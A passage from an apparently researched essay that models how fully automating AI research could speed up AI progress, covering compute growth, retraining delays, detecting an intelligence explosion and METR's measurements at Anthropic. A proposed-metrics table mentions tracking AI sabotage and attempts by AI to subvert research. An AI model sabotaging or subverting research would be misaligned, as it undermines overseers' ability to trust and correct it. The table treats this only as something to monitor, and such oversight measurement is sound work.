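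When labour is included, the settled pace of progress still changes in proportion to the growth rate of computing power, as long as labour growth slows by the same proportion. For human researchers, that is an extra assumption. After full automation, it follows from the setup because the AI researchers run on the chips. In that case k equals (p + q)c, so halving c, the growth rate of computing power, halves the settled pace even if the feedback loop is strong.

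It therefore matters whether companies can keep adding chips at the recent rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. OpenAI could grow faster than the world because it took a growing share of the chips, which can't continue for long. If Anthropic and OpenAI together started with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled it every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years.

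Growth in chip production has already slowed. Epoch AI's Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are some signs of further slowing, but Epoch AI notes that they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at that rate too.

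Forecasts differ on how long fast growth can continue:

- Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from 2025, projects that the largest models of 2030 could use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest models of the time, which is about fourfold growth a year. It names investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a change.
- OpenAI's own spending projections, as Whitfill and colleagues convert them into computing power, continue close to the past trend until about 2028 and then slow. In their model, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.
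- Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. Applied to fourfold growth, that would mean about 1.5-fold a year.

Money is the main reason to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies' growth depends on total chip production, fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it.

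Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. Part of that growth came from longer training runs. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that runs will reach nine months by around 2027, beyond which extra length is probably not worthwhile. To keep training compute growing as fast, companies could train on more chips at once, but this would leave fewer for experiments.

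If spending on chips stopped growing, new chips would still improve. Epoch AI finds that their performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. With constant spending, the stock of computing power would grow at about that rate in the long run, which is close to Nesov's forecast.

The next table shows the settled pace for different rates of growth in the simple case. Speedups are relative to human researchers whose computing power grows fourfold a year.

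| Yearly growth of computing power | Software progress | Total AI progress | Months for the gap in doubling time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 4.4 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 3-fold | 3.5 | 2.2 | 13 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.9 | 1.8 | 15 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 | 34 |

With 1.5-fold growth in computing power, total AI progress would settle below its old pace even with full automation. Without automation, it would be about 0.4 times the old pace if the human workforce kept doubling every year. Automation would therefore double the pace relative to no automation, but people might see a return to roughly normal progress.

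The date of automation therefore affects the long-run speedup as much as some of the model's more technical inputs. A company that automated research in 2027 could expect at least a year or two of fast growth in chips, while one that automated in the early 2030s might get the same initial jump just as its supply of new chips was slowing. The last column of the table also shows that the speedup takes longer to settle when growth is slower. With 1.5-fold growth, the size of the initial jump would still matter several years later.

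### Automating chip research as well

So far, the growth of computing power has come from outside the feedback loop. But AI systems could also design better chips, and robots could build more factories to make them. The contribution from new chips would then grow as AI improved, and the pace of progress might never level off.

Forethought estimates the returns for each of these loops separately. For chip technology, which covers research at companies that design chips and make chip-manufacturing equipment, past data suggest an r of about 3 for human labour. Better chips also allow more capable models to be trained, which might double r to 6, and the loss of easy improvements might then reduce it to 4. Physical limits to current chip designs could reduce it further, but Forethought still expects it to be comfortably above 1. It estimates about a 65% chance that the chip-technology loop alone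 would sustain accelerating progress, and about 80% for chip production.

When several loops operate together, their r values roughly add up, so software with an r of 0.7 would need another 0.3 from chips for progress to accelerate. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% with software and chip technology combined, and at about 90% with chip production included. These are rough judgements that leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

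Partial automation could be enough to produce explosive growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the feedback between fields, together with the extra research that a richer economy can pay for, outweighs diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the model becomes infinite.

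A rough calculation with Forethought's figures shows why 5% can matter so much. If AI did 5% of the work in chip research and the returns there were 4, the chip loop would add about 0.2 to r. If software had an r of 0.7, the total would be 0.9, and the feedback factor would rise from 3.3 to 10, though progress would still not explode. If software had an r of only 0.4, the feedback factor would rise from 1.7 to just 2.5. With software at 0.85, the total would pass 1.

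The economic loop in Davidson and colleagues' model is also relevant to the forecasts of computing power. Fourfold growth seems unaffordable if the economy grows at its usual rate, but automated research might raise output enough to pay for more chips. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. It is much less certain that AI would do this in factories and construction than in software research.

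Chips would also add to the speedup later than software would. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and that building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about as long. Unless AI greatly shortened those times, most of the speedup in the first year or two would come from software. A company's progress could speed up at first, slow for a while, and then speed up again as the new chips arrived.

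## How gradual automation and retraining time shrink the speedup

The calculations so far treat full automation as a single jump from research by unaided people, and they assume that each software improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, AI takes over research gradually, and many improvements don't help until the company trains a new model. Both facts reduce the speedup at full automation, although gradual automation also brings some of it earlier.

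### Easy improvements that earlier AI has already made

By the time AI can do all the research, weaker systems will have been helping for years. Progress just before full automation will already be much faster than it was without AI, so full automation will add a smaller speedup. Progress after full automation will also be slower than a comparison with unaided researchers suggests, because the weaker systems will have made many of the easy improvements.

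In the simple model, the pace falls by about β percent for every 1% that software is ahead of where researchers would have got it by that date without AI. With r at 0.7 and p at 0.3, β is 0.43. A speedup of 15 then shrinks to about 8 if AI assistants have put software six months ahead, and to about 5 if they have put it a year ahead. Davidson and Houlden's median of 8, which they set low partly for this reason, is about right for a six-month lead. (Figures in this section without a named source are new calculations.)

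Anthropic may already have a longer lead than that. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research at the company. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

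Doubling total progress takes much more than twice the labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that software progress would have to be two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast. Easy improvements also run out sooner at the higher pace, so AI has to help more and more to maintain it. Cotra therefore guesses that researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI, which is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

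These figures give a rough check on how fast easy improvements run out. If software had improved three times as fast for a year, it would be two years ahead of its old trend. With β at 0.43, researchers would then have to work about 1,000 times as fast to maintain that pace, far more than anyone reports. If total progress was only 1.4 times as fast, they would have to work about 22 times as fast, much closer to the staff's reports. So either the acceleration was smaller than METR's central estimate, or easy improvements are running out more slowly than these inputs imply. New methods may also have opened up more easy improvements. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the recent acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error.

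### Forethought's gradual version of the model

Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper includes a variant in which automation is gradual. At the start, AI adds 10% to the usual pace of software progress. The boost then grows steadily to a maximum drawn from the same range as before, 2 to 32. This takes five years, about how long they expect computing power to keep growing rapidly.

The variant also changes two other inputs. The median r rises from 1.2 to 1.7, because the lower value allowed for software progress before full automation, which the variant now simulates directly. The effective limit is three years of total progress further away, at between 9 and 19 years, because the simulation starts with less advanced software. The table shows the share of runs that compress a given amount of total AI progress into a short period.

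| Total AI progress | Period | Sudden automation | Gradual automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | One year | 56% | 59% |
| At least 3 years | Four months | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years | One year | 17% | 32% |
| At least 10 years | Four months | 12% | 24% |

The gradual version produces more extreme outcomes, which Davidson and Houlden attribute to its higher r and more distant limit rather than to earlier AI assistance. About 42% of runs start with r below the threshold of 1 under the original range, compared with about 26% under the new one. A fair test of the effect of earlier assistance would give both versions the same r and the same distance to the limit at full automation.

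The results are also based on the fastest period in each run, which may come before or after full automation, so they can't show how much faster research becomes at the moment of full automation.

The size of a fading speedup depends heavily on how long full automation takes to arrive. Suppose r is 0.7 and AI assistance rises steadily until it would make unaided research 15 times as fast. If that takes five years, software is improving only about 1.2 times as fast as before when full automation arrives, because ideas get harder to find almost as quickly as the assistance improves. If it takes one year, software is improving 2.2 times as fast.

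Software improves by about 3.1 orders of magnitude (OOMs) during the one-year ramp. In the following year, with a fixed stock of chips, it improves by only 2.0. Someone who started measuring at full automation would therefore miss most of the speedup. This calculation uses the same β as before, so it may exaggerate how quickly the easy improvements run out.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2026 that full automation would probably speed up AI progress greatly even without an intelligence explosion. There would be a one-time increase in research labour, and additional computing power would become more valuable because it would provide more and better researchers as well as more experiments. Davidson built the speed-up calculator, with its feedback multiplier of 1/(1 − r), in response to this argument.

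The second reason is stronger if human labour has contributed little to recent progress, which Greenblatt thinks is the case. AI companies have roughly tripled their staff each year while their computing power has grown about fourfold. But new employees need training and the supply of good candidates is shrinking, so Greenblatt estimates that tripling the staff helps about as much as doubling it with equally good people who need no training. Because people working in parallel are less efficient, that doubling is equivalent to making existing staff only 1.3 times as fast. If chips have driven most of the progress while adding almost no research labour, they should drive more of it once the AI running on them does research.

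Greenblatt also considers how automation might affect competition. Research labour would become similar across companies, so a company would need more computing power than its rivals to keep its lead. A leader far enough ahead in software might be able to acquire that computing power. Investors in a trailing company might even press it to sell its chips to the leader. Buying those chips would speed up the leader further without adding to the world's supply.

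Greenblatt accepts the point about easy improvements and makes a rough adjustment for it in Forethought's model. Greenblatt compares fully automated research with research that uses the AI systems of eight months earlier, and enters that speedup, which is smaller than the speedup over unaided humans. This gives about 2.5 years of AI progress in the first year. Greenblatt didn't use Forethought's gradual version because its five-year ramp seemed unrealistically long and makes the one-time speedup hard to see.

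With fixed chips and Davidson and Houlden's other central values, 2.5 years of total progress in one year requires an initial speedup of 5 if r is exactly 1, about 6 if r is 0.9 and 14 if r is 0.7. A speedup of 14 would be high for an estimate that already allows for earlier assistance, so Greenblatt's figure is more plausible if r is just below the threshold than if it is well below.

The comparison with systems from eight months earlier is also a compromise. Entering only the additional speedup would understate the pace of research if those systems had already raised it well above its old level, though it could be about right if ideas had become harder to find in the meantime. A model that tracked both effects would be better than an adjustment to f.

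#### A run that just misses an explosion

Greenblatt's other estimate comes from the *AI Futures Model*, a 2026 simulation by Eli Lifland and colleagues. Forethought's main model starts at full automation and treats all research labour as one input. The *AI Futures Model* treats coding separately from the rest of research and represents shortages of computing power for experiments in more detail.

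In a run that falls just short of a software explosion, the year after full automation brings a little over two years of AI progress. This is enough to go from AI that can automate AI research to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task they can do remotely.

During the same year, AI's speedup of software research rises from 24-fold to 270-fold. These multipliers presumably compare AI research with what unaided people could achieve at the same moment, when the easy improvements are gone. They can't be relative to the pace of the early 2020s, because even 24 times that pace would bring far more than two years of progress. The multiplier can rise more than tenfold while actual progress speeds up much less, because unaided people would be making hardly any progress by then.

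Greenblatt suspects that the *AI Futures Model* somewhat underestimates the speedup. Outside coding, it effectively counts no benefit from AI researchers being faster or more numerous. It also leaves out that a company with plenty of labour but few chips might shift to research that needs fewer experiments. Another participant in the online discussion replied that the model's more detailed treatment of compute might make it better than Forethought's formula for estimating a one-time speedup, since the formula lets labour replace experiments too easily.

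Both criticisms are reasonable, and they would move the estimate in opposite directions, so around two years seems plausible for a near miss. But the agreement between the two models is weak evidence, because Greenblatt picked the inputs for one and chose a run close to the threshold in the other. If r were 0.5 or 0.6, the first year would probably bring less progress. Greenblatt also warns that computing power may be growing more slowly by then, in which case any speedup would start from a lower pace.

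### Why improvements have to wait for retraining

Some improvements help immediately, such as giving AI researchers better prompts and tools, or storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run. But a better way to train models from scratch produces better AI researchers only after the company has trained a new model with it. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the length of a frontier training run at about three months.

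Retraining becomes a bottleneck if research speeds up and training doesn't. A company can shorten its training runs by giving up some of the gain in capability. When training becomes twice as efficient, the company can train an equally capable model in half the time instead of training a better one. This works only if the company can run the same sequence of computations in the shorter time.

In an accelerating case, software might have to double five times before the pace of research doubles. Halving the length of training as well takes a sixth doubling, so progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20% longer. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining means it doubles with every two.

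If progress is slowing, the company can instead lengthen its training runs over time, which makes its models more capable. In the retraining variant of Davidson and Houlden's model, the fade exponent therefore drops from δ to δ/(1 + δ). With r at 0.7, the pace halves after 8.8 doublings of software instead of 7.8. With an initial speedup of 8, the halving takes 4.7 months instead of 4.2, and the first year brings 4.8 OOMs of software progress instead of 4.6.

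Including retraining time hardly changes the simulation's results. With retraining, 57% of runs compress at least three years of total progress into one year, versus 56% without it. For ten years of progress, the figures are 19% and 17%. These differences are probably mostly chance, since Davidson and Houlden's main simulation, which also leaves out retraining, gives 57% and 18%.

#### When training runs are still long

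This variant assumes that training runs have already shortened by the time of full automation. Forethought also considers a case in which automation arrives suddenly and the last training run took 100 days. Half of the chips then search for better training methods while the other half keep training the model. After 60 days, each new unit of training is worth four old ones. But the model's total effective training has grown only 1.6-fold, because most of it comes from the original 100 days.

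In the main example, retraining delays an explosion from about 5 months after automation to about 16. If the last training run took only 30 days, retraining roughly doubles the time to an explosion instead of tripling it. These examples all have r above 1, so they don't show how much retraining would shrink a speedup that fades. The delay should matter more in that case, because the first few months are the fastest.

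The losses from gradual automation and retraining time therefore partly offset each other. A sudden jump leaves more easy improvements for the new AI researchers to find, but the company's training runs are still slow when it happens. Gradual automation makes the jump smaller but gives the company time to shorten its training runs first. Subtracting both losses in full would overstate the total, because when one is near its largest, the other is near its smallest.

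### How many generations fit into a short burst

Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the *generation time*. In one cycle, AI researchers might design a better training process, the company would train a new model with it, and the new model would take over the research. Ord uses the idea mainly to show that progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, which seems very unlikely in practice.

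The generation time is how long one trip around the loop takes, while the doubling time also depends on how much each trip achieves. In one of Ord's examples, a process that quadruples every two seconds has the same doubling time as one that doubles every second, but its loop takes twice as long. The smooth formulas for a fading speedup use only the doubling time and assume that every small improvement immediately produces more research labour.

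The next table shows what happens when labour improves only with each new model. It uses an r of 0.7, an initial speedup of 8 and a fixed stock of chips. The company starts a new training run as soon as the last one ends, and each model includes only the improvements that researchers found before its training began.

| Length of a training run | OOMs of software found in the first year | OOMs in the best model after a year | The same in years of total AI progress |
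|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| One month | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Three months | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Six months | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

If training runs take three months, the first model to include the automated researchers' discoveries arrives after six months. Its software is about 17 times better, or four doublings all at once. In the smooth version, the pace would already have halved by then. The company therefore relies on the first generation of AI researchers during what should have been the fastest months, and their labour doesn't grow while ideas get harder to find.

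After a year, the best model in use is about one year of total progress ahead of where it started, no more than it would have been at the old pace. Automation still sped up progress, because with fixed chips and software research at its old pace, total progress would have been half as fast. But someone who saw only the released models might not notice much change.

The table overstates the delay. It assumes that every improvement needs a full training run, although many don't, and that runs stay the same length. Davidson and Houlden also say that their estimate of the initial speedup already allows for training time, so applying both corrections counts some of the loss twice. The real loss is probably between the loss in the table and the tiny change in the retraining variant.

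How much the loop can speed up depends on which improvements matter most. Ord notes that loop times range from seconds, for improvements to the scaffolding around a model, to decades, for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology. Improving pretraining takes months. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher. An AI system could redesign its own scaffolding many times a day, but without changes to the model itself, the gains would probably run out quickly.

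### If models learn deep skills only when retrained

One critic in the online discussion of Greenblatt's argument thinks the retraining delay could eliminate the speedup. The critic accepts that AI might automate all research, including building its own successors, but argues that with current methods, a model acquires deep skills only during training. Between releases, it can reason only with the skills it already has, so it might think 200 times as fast as a person and still make slow progress on a problem that requires learning one new thing after another.

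In this view, routine research would speed up but soon run out of easy improvements. The rest would proceed at roughly its usual pace or slower, because people, unlike AI, can learn new ideas while they work on a problem. The critic also expects much of today's acceleration to disappear once companies scale up computing power more slowly, since larger experiments are what keep making new, easy improvements available.

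Greenblatt replied that this sounded more like AI that automates about 98% of AI research than like full automation. Such AI could do almost everything within the current approach but couldn't find new approaches. Greenblatt also doubts that the two abilities are so cleanly separated, because AI that could fully automate work within the current approach would have to be at least reasonably good at finding significant advances in general. And if AI pushed the current approach to its limits, the resulting systems would probably be capable enough to find a way past them.

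The critic rejected that description, arguing that the AI systems could also find new approaches, but slowly, as human researchers do. Both positions are consistent with the definition of full automation, so the disagreement is mainly about the initial speedup, f. If faster thinking added nothing because learning limited the pace of research, only the thirtyfold increase in the number of researchers would help, and the simple model's speedup would fall from 15 to 2.8.

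Some evidence suggests that current models struggle to find new methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether recent frontier models could match a training technique from a paper they had never seen. The technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The critic would expect this result, but so would Greenblatt, since these models haven't reached full automation. The test covers a single technique, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

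METR's finding doesn't settle the disagreement either. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic. But the critic claims that the acceleration depends on computing power continuing to grow rapidly, which it did throughout the period METR studied.

The objection is weaker if AI systems can learn in parallel. Thousands of copies could work on different problems, and the company could train the next model on what they all found. As another participant pointed out, AI systems could also learn from the full record of every experiment, while people pass on only part of what they know. A model that learned only every three months might still gain more experience each time than any human researcher could in years. Learning in parallel wouldn't help with problems where each lesson depends on the one before, and nobody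 knows how much of AI research is like that.

If the critic is right, the speedup would be small at first and jump only when someone found a way for models to learn deep skills quickly, which could be years after full automation. Automated researchers could find that way themselves. The critic gives a 50% chance that by 2032 or 2033 AI will learn faster than human researchers and begin to speed up even non-routine research considerably.

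## Telling a fading speedup from an explosion while it is happening

An explosion and a fading speedup begin with the same jump, because full automation multiplies research labour whatever the value of r. They differ only in whether later doublings of software get faster or slower. If r is close to 1, doubling times change so little that a company could go through many doublings without knowing which was happening.

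### How slowly the two paths separate

With p at 0.3 and r at 0.9, the fade exponent makes each doubling take 2.3% longer than the last. With r at 1.1, each takes about 1.9% less time. The table assumes that software doubled every three months before automation and that the initial speedup is 8. (Figures in this section without a named source are new calculations.)

| Doublings completed | Next doubling, r = 0.9 | Next doubling, r = 1.1 | Days so far, r = 0.9 | Days so far, r = 1.1 |
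|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.4 days | 11.4 days | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 12.8 days | 10.4 days | 60 | 55 |
| 10 | 14.4 days | 9.4 days | 127 | 105 |
| 20 | 18.1 days | 7.8 days | 287 | 192 |

After five doublings, the next one takes 12% longer than the first if the speedup is fading and 9% less time if it is exploding, a difference of about two and a half days. A company whose training runs take three months would not have finished a new model by the end of those five doublings.

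A fading speedup and an explosion are easier to tell apart when r is further from 1. After five doublings, the next one takes 56% longer than the first if r is 0.7 and 21% less time if r is 1.3. A larger labour exponent, p, also makes the difference visible sooner. Chan and colleagues work through an explosion in which r is about 1.4 and p is 1.4, so each doubling takes only 76% as long as the last. After five doublings, the next would take about a quarter as long as the first, which would be hard to miss. With the same r and a p of 0.3, it would still take three quarters as long.

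### Errors in measuring software progress

Existing measurements are much too rough to detect a difference of two or three days. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Chan and colleagues use a newer estimate of 4.5 months. They also cite a finding that the price of reaching a given level of ability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability, which means it halved every 1.2 to 3.8 months. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that fall.

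These ranges make the problem look worse than it is in one respect, because an error that stays the same doesn't affect the trend. If a test made every doubling look 50% longer than it was, the measured doublings would still get longer or shorter at the true rate.

But most estimates are averages over several years, and an average can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. When Ho and Whitfill estimated r, for example, they had only an average growth rate for software, so they had to assume steady progress.

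Suppose an analyst could time each doubling separately, with independent errors that were typically 10%. With an r of 0.9 or 1.1, the analyst would need 10 or 11 doublings, or about four months, to show that the trend was unlikely to be due to chance. With typical errors of 30%, it would take more than 20 doublings, or about ten months in the fading case and seven in the explosive one. By then, software would have made progress that would have taken more than five years at its old pace.

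### Other causes of a changing pace

Even a clear trend could have a cause other than r, such as growth in computing power. If r is below 1 and the company keeps adding chips, the pace of progress settles at a constant level. With r at 0.9 and fourfold growth in computing power, that level is about nine times the old pace. A company that jumped to eight times its old pace would therefore speed up slightly, even though its speedup would fade without the new chips. The sixth doubling would take about 1% less time than the first if r is 0.9, and 19% less if r is 1.1. Because progress would accelerate in both cases, an analyst would have to subtract the effect of the new chips before drawing any conclusion about r.

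Rising automation has a similar effect. While AI is taking over more of the research, labour grows faster than it would from software improvements alone, so progress can accelerate even when r is well below 1, as in the earlier example of a one-year ramp to full automation. An analyst can infer little about r from the trend until automation is complete or they can measure how much of the work AI has taken over.

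New methods can also change the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, with the change coming roughly when reasoning models appeared. It also fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, seemingly because of reasoning models. An explosion would also produce a hyperbola, so a good hyperbolic fit can't establish that a feedback loop is responsible.

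The length of tasks that AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute and companies can no longer scale it up so quickly.

A total's growth rate can rise even when the growth rates of its parts do not. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. Software progress could accelerate in the same way if fine-tuning improved faster than pretraining and came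 to account for more of the gains.

#### What benchmarks miss

Benchmarks can distort the trend in either direction. When models approach the top of a test, their scores level off and progress seems to fade. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If automated researchers mostly improved models' judgement on long, open-ended projects, tests with clear answers might show a slowdown that wasn't real.

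Training aimed at the tests can make progress look faster than it is. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, AI companies pay for training data that looks almost identical to popular benchmarks, so a steep rise in scores may only mean that they have started training for a different benchmark. This is a good reason to distrust a jump on a single test, but it explains a lasting acceleration across many tests less convincingly, because companies would have to keep increasing this kind of training.

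### What companies and evaluators measure now

Current figures for how much AI speeds up AI research measure three different things: how much code AI writes, how much more productive researchers are, and how fast AI improves. The amount of code AI writes can rise enormously while the speed of AI improvement rises much less.

#### Code

Anthropic has reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. That doesn't necessarily mean they produce eight times as much useful code. METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates, describes a test in which software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic checks.

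In a July 2026 note, METR's Thomas Kwa estimates what the eightfold increase in code output implies for productivity. If coding and other research tasks are strong complements, researchers who code faster are soon held up by the other tasks and spend less of their time coding. An eightfold increase would then require AI to make coding at least 23 times as fast, and researchers would be about 2.75 times as productive overall. If the tasks are close substitutes, researchers spend almost all their time coding, and the increase requires only about 4.2 times as much code per hour. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone plausibly make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

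#### Productivity

Direct estimates of productivity vary widely. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from early 2026, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year and 1.6 times as fast a few months later. Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains, first 4-fold and later 12-fold.

Surveys like these are weak evidence. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and for the wording and detail of its questions, and said that it is generally hard to get accurate answers to such questions. People may also count tasks that they wouldn't have bothered with before AI made them quick, so METR's own survey that month asked separately how much faster people worked and how much more valuable their work was.

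Randomised experiments avoid these problems but have others. In February 2026, METR reported that its latest experiment with software developers had become unreliable because more developers were refusing to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who took part probably benefited less from AI than those who refused, so the experiment likely underestimated the speedup. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

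It is also uncertain how much a given productivity gain speeds up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that making researchers about 5 times as fast would be enough, and cites a model that puts the figure at about 8 times. Two people who agreed that researchers were four times as productive could therefore disagree about whether AI progress had nearly doubled or hardly changed.

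#### Pace

The most direct measurement of the pace is METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Growth was 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all the evidence, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

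METR found a lower ratio, 1.4, when it included other companies' models, and it offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, in which case the higher figure could be right.

Small differences in the speedup matter because Anthropic's safety policy treats an AI-caused doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speedup had not reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below two and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Available methods cannot reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2.

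Whether the acceleration was a single step or part of a continuing rise matters more for predicting what comes next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

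The estimated speedup can also depend on where the analyst splits the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes an earlier analysis in which Anthropic split its own trend at different models. Progress became 1.86 times as fast with the split at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast with the split one model later, at Opus 4.6. The second figure was higher because the later period was short and one unusually good model dominated it. Anyone trying to detect an explosion early would have to rely on short periods like this.

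None of these figures is an estimate of r. People still do much of the work at Anthropic, and according to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. The acceleration so far therefore mostly reflects how much labour AI has added. The most relevant evidence on r is METR's finding, as Lorica describes it, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts somewhat against a steep early fade, but it is also consistent with an r of 0.9, which wouldn't produce a visible bottleneck.

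### Metrics that would help

Better records could reduce the uncertainty. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how much of AI research is automated, how fast AI improves and how well people oversee the work.

| Source of evidence | Proposed metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; AI compared with people and mixed teams; how often oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance |
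| Surveys | Staff reports of AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company records | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its compute; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

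Most of these measures track automation or oversight, which could look the same whether r was 0.9 or 1.1. The most useful one for telling a fade from an explosion is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given performance, because it measures software progress directly. But the paper defines it as a yearly change. If software doubled every 11 days, a yearly figure would combine about 30 doublings, so companies would need to measure it at least monthly.

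To estimate r, an analyst also needs to know how much research labour produced each improvement. After full automation, the number of human researchers would no longer be a measure of that labour. How companies divide compute between AI researchers and experiments would be a better guide, and Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report it.

How companies divide their compute might also show what they expect. Interconnects argues that if research had a strong feedback loop, companies would move chips from serving customers to research. A falling share of compute for research would then suggest weak returns. This sign is easy to misread, because a company also needs revenue from customers to buy its next chips.

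According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has reported its contributors' productivity, AI's role in development and the resources used. OpenAI has reported similar measures, along with the speed of experiments and how often people have to step in on tasks of different lengths. These measures help track automation, but they don't show how much software improves for each increase in labour.

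The figures that would distinguish a fading speedup from an explosion are commercially sensitive. Bot Mutiny reports that METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks at Anthropic but could not publish them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that companies confidentially report to governments how they divide their compute and what share of their spending goes to it, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. Totals would protect companies' secrets, but they could hide an explosion at a single company.

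### Estimating r by experiment

Researchers could use experiments to estimate r before full automation. Ho and Whitfill propose three kinds. One would separate gains due to better data from gains due to better algorithms by controlling which data and algorithms each training run uses. Another would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they achieve. The last would test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in larger ones.

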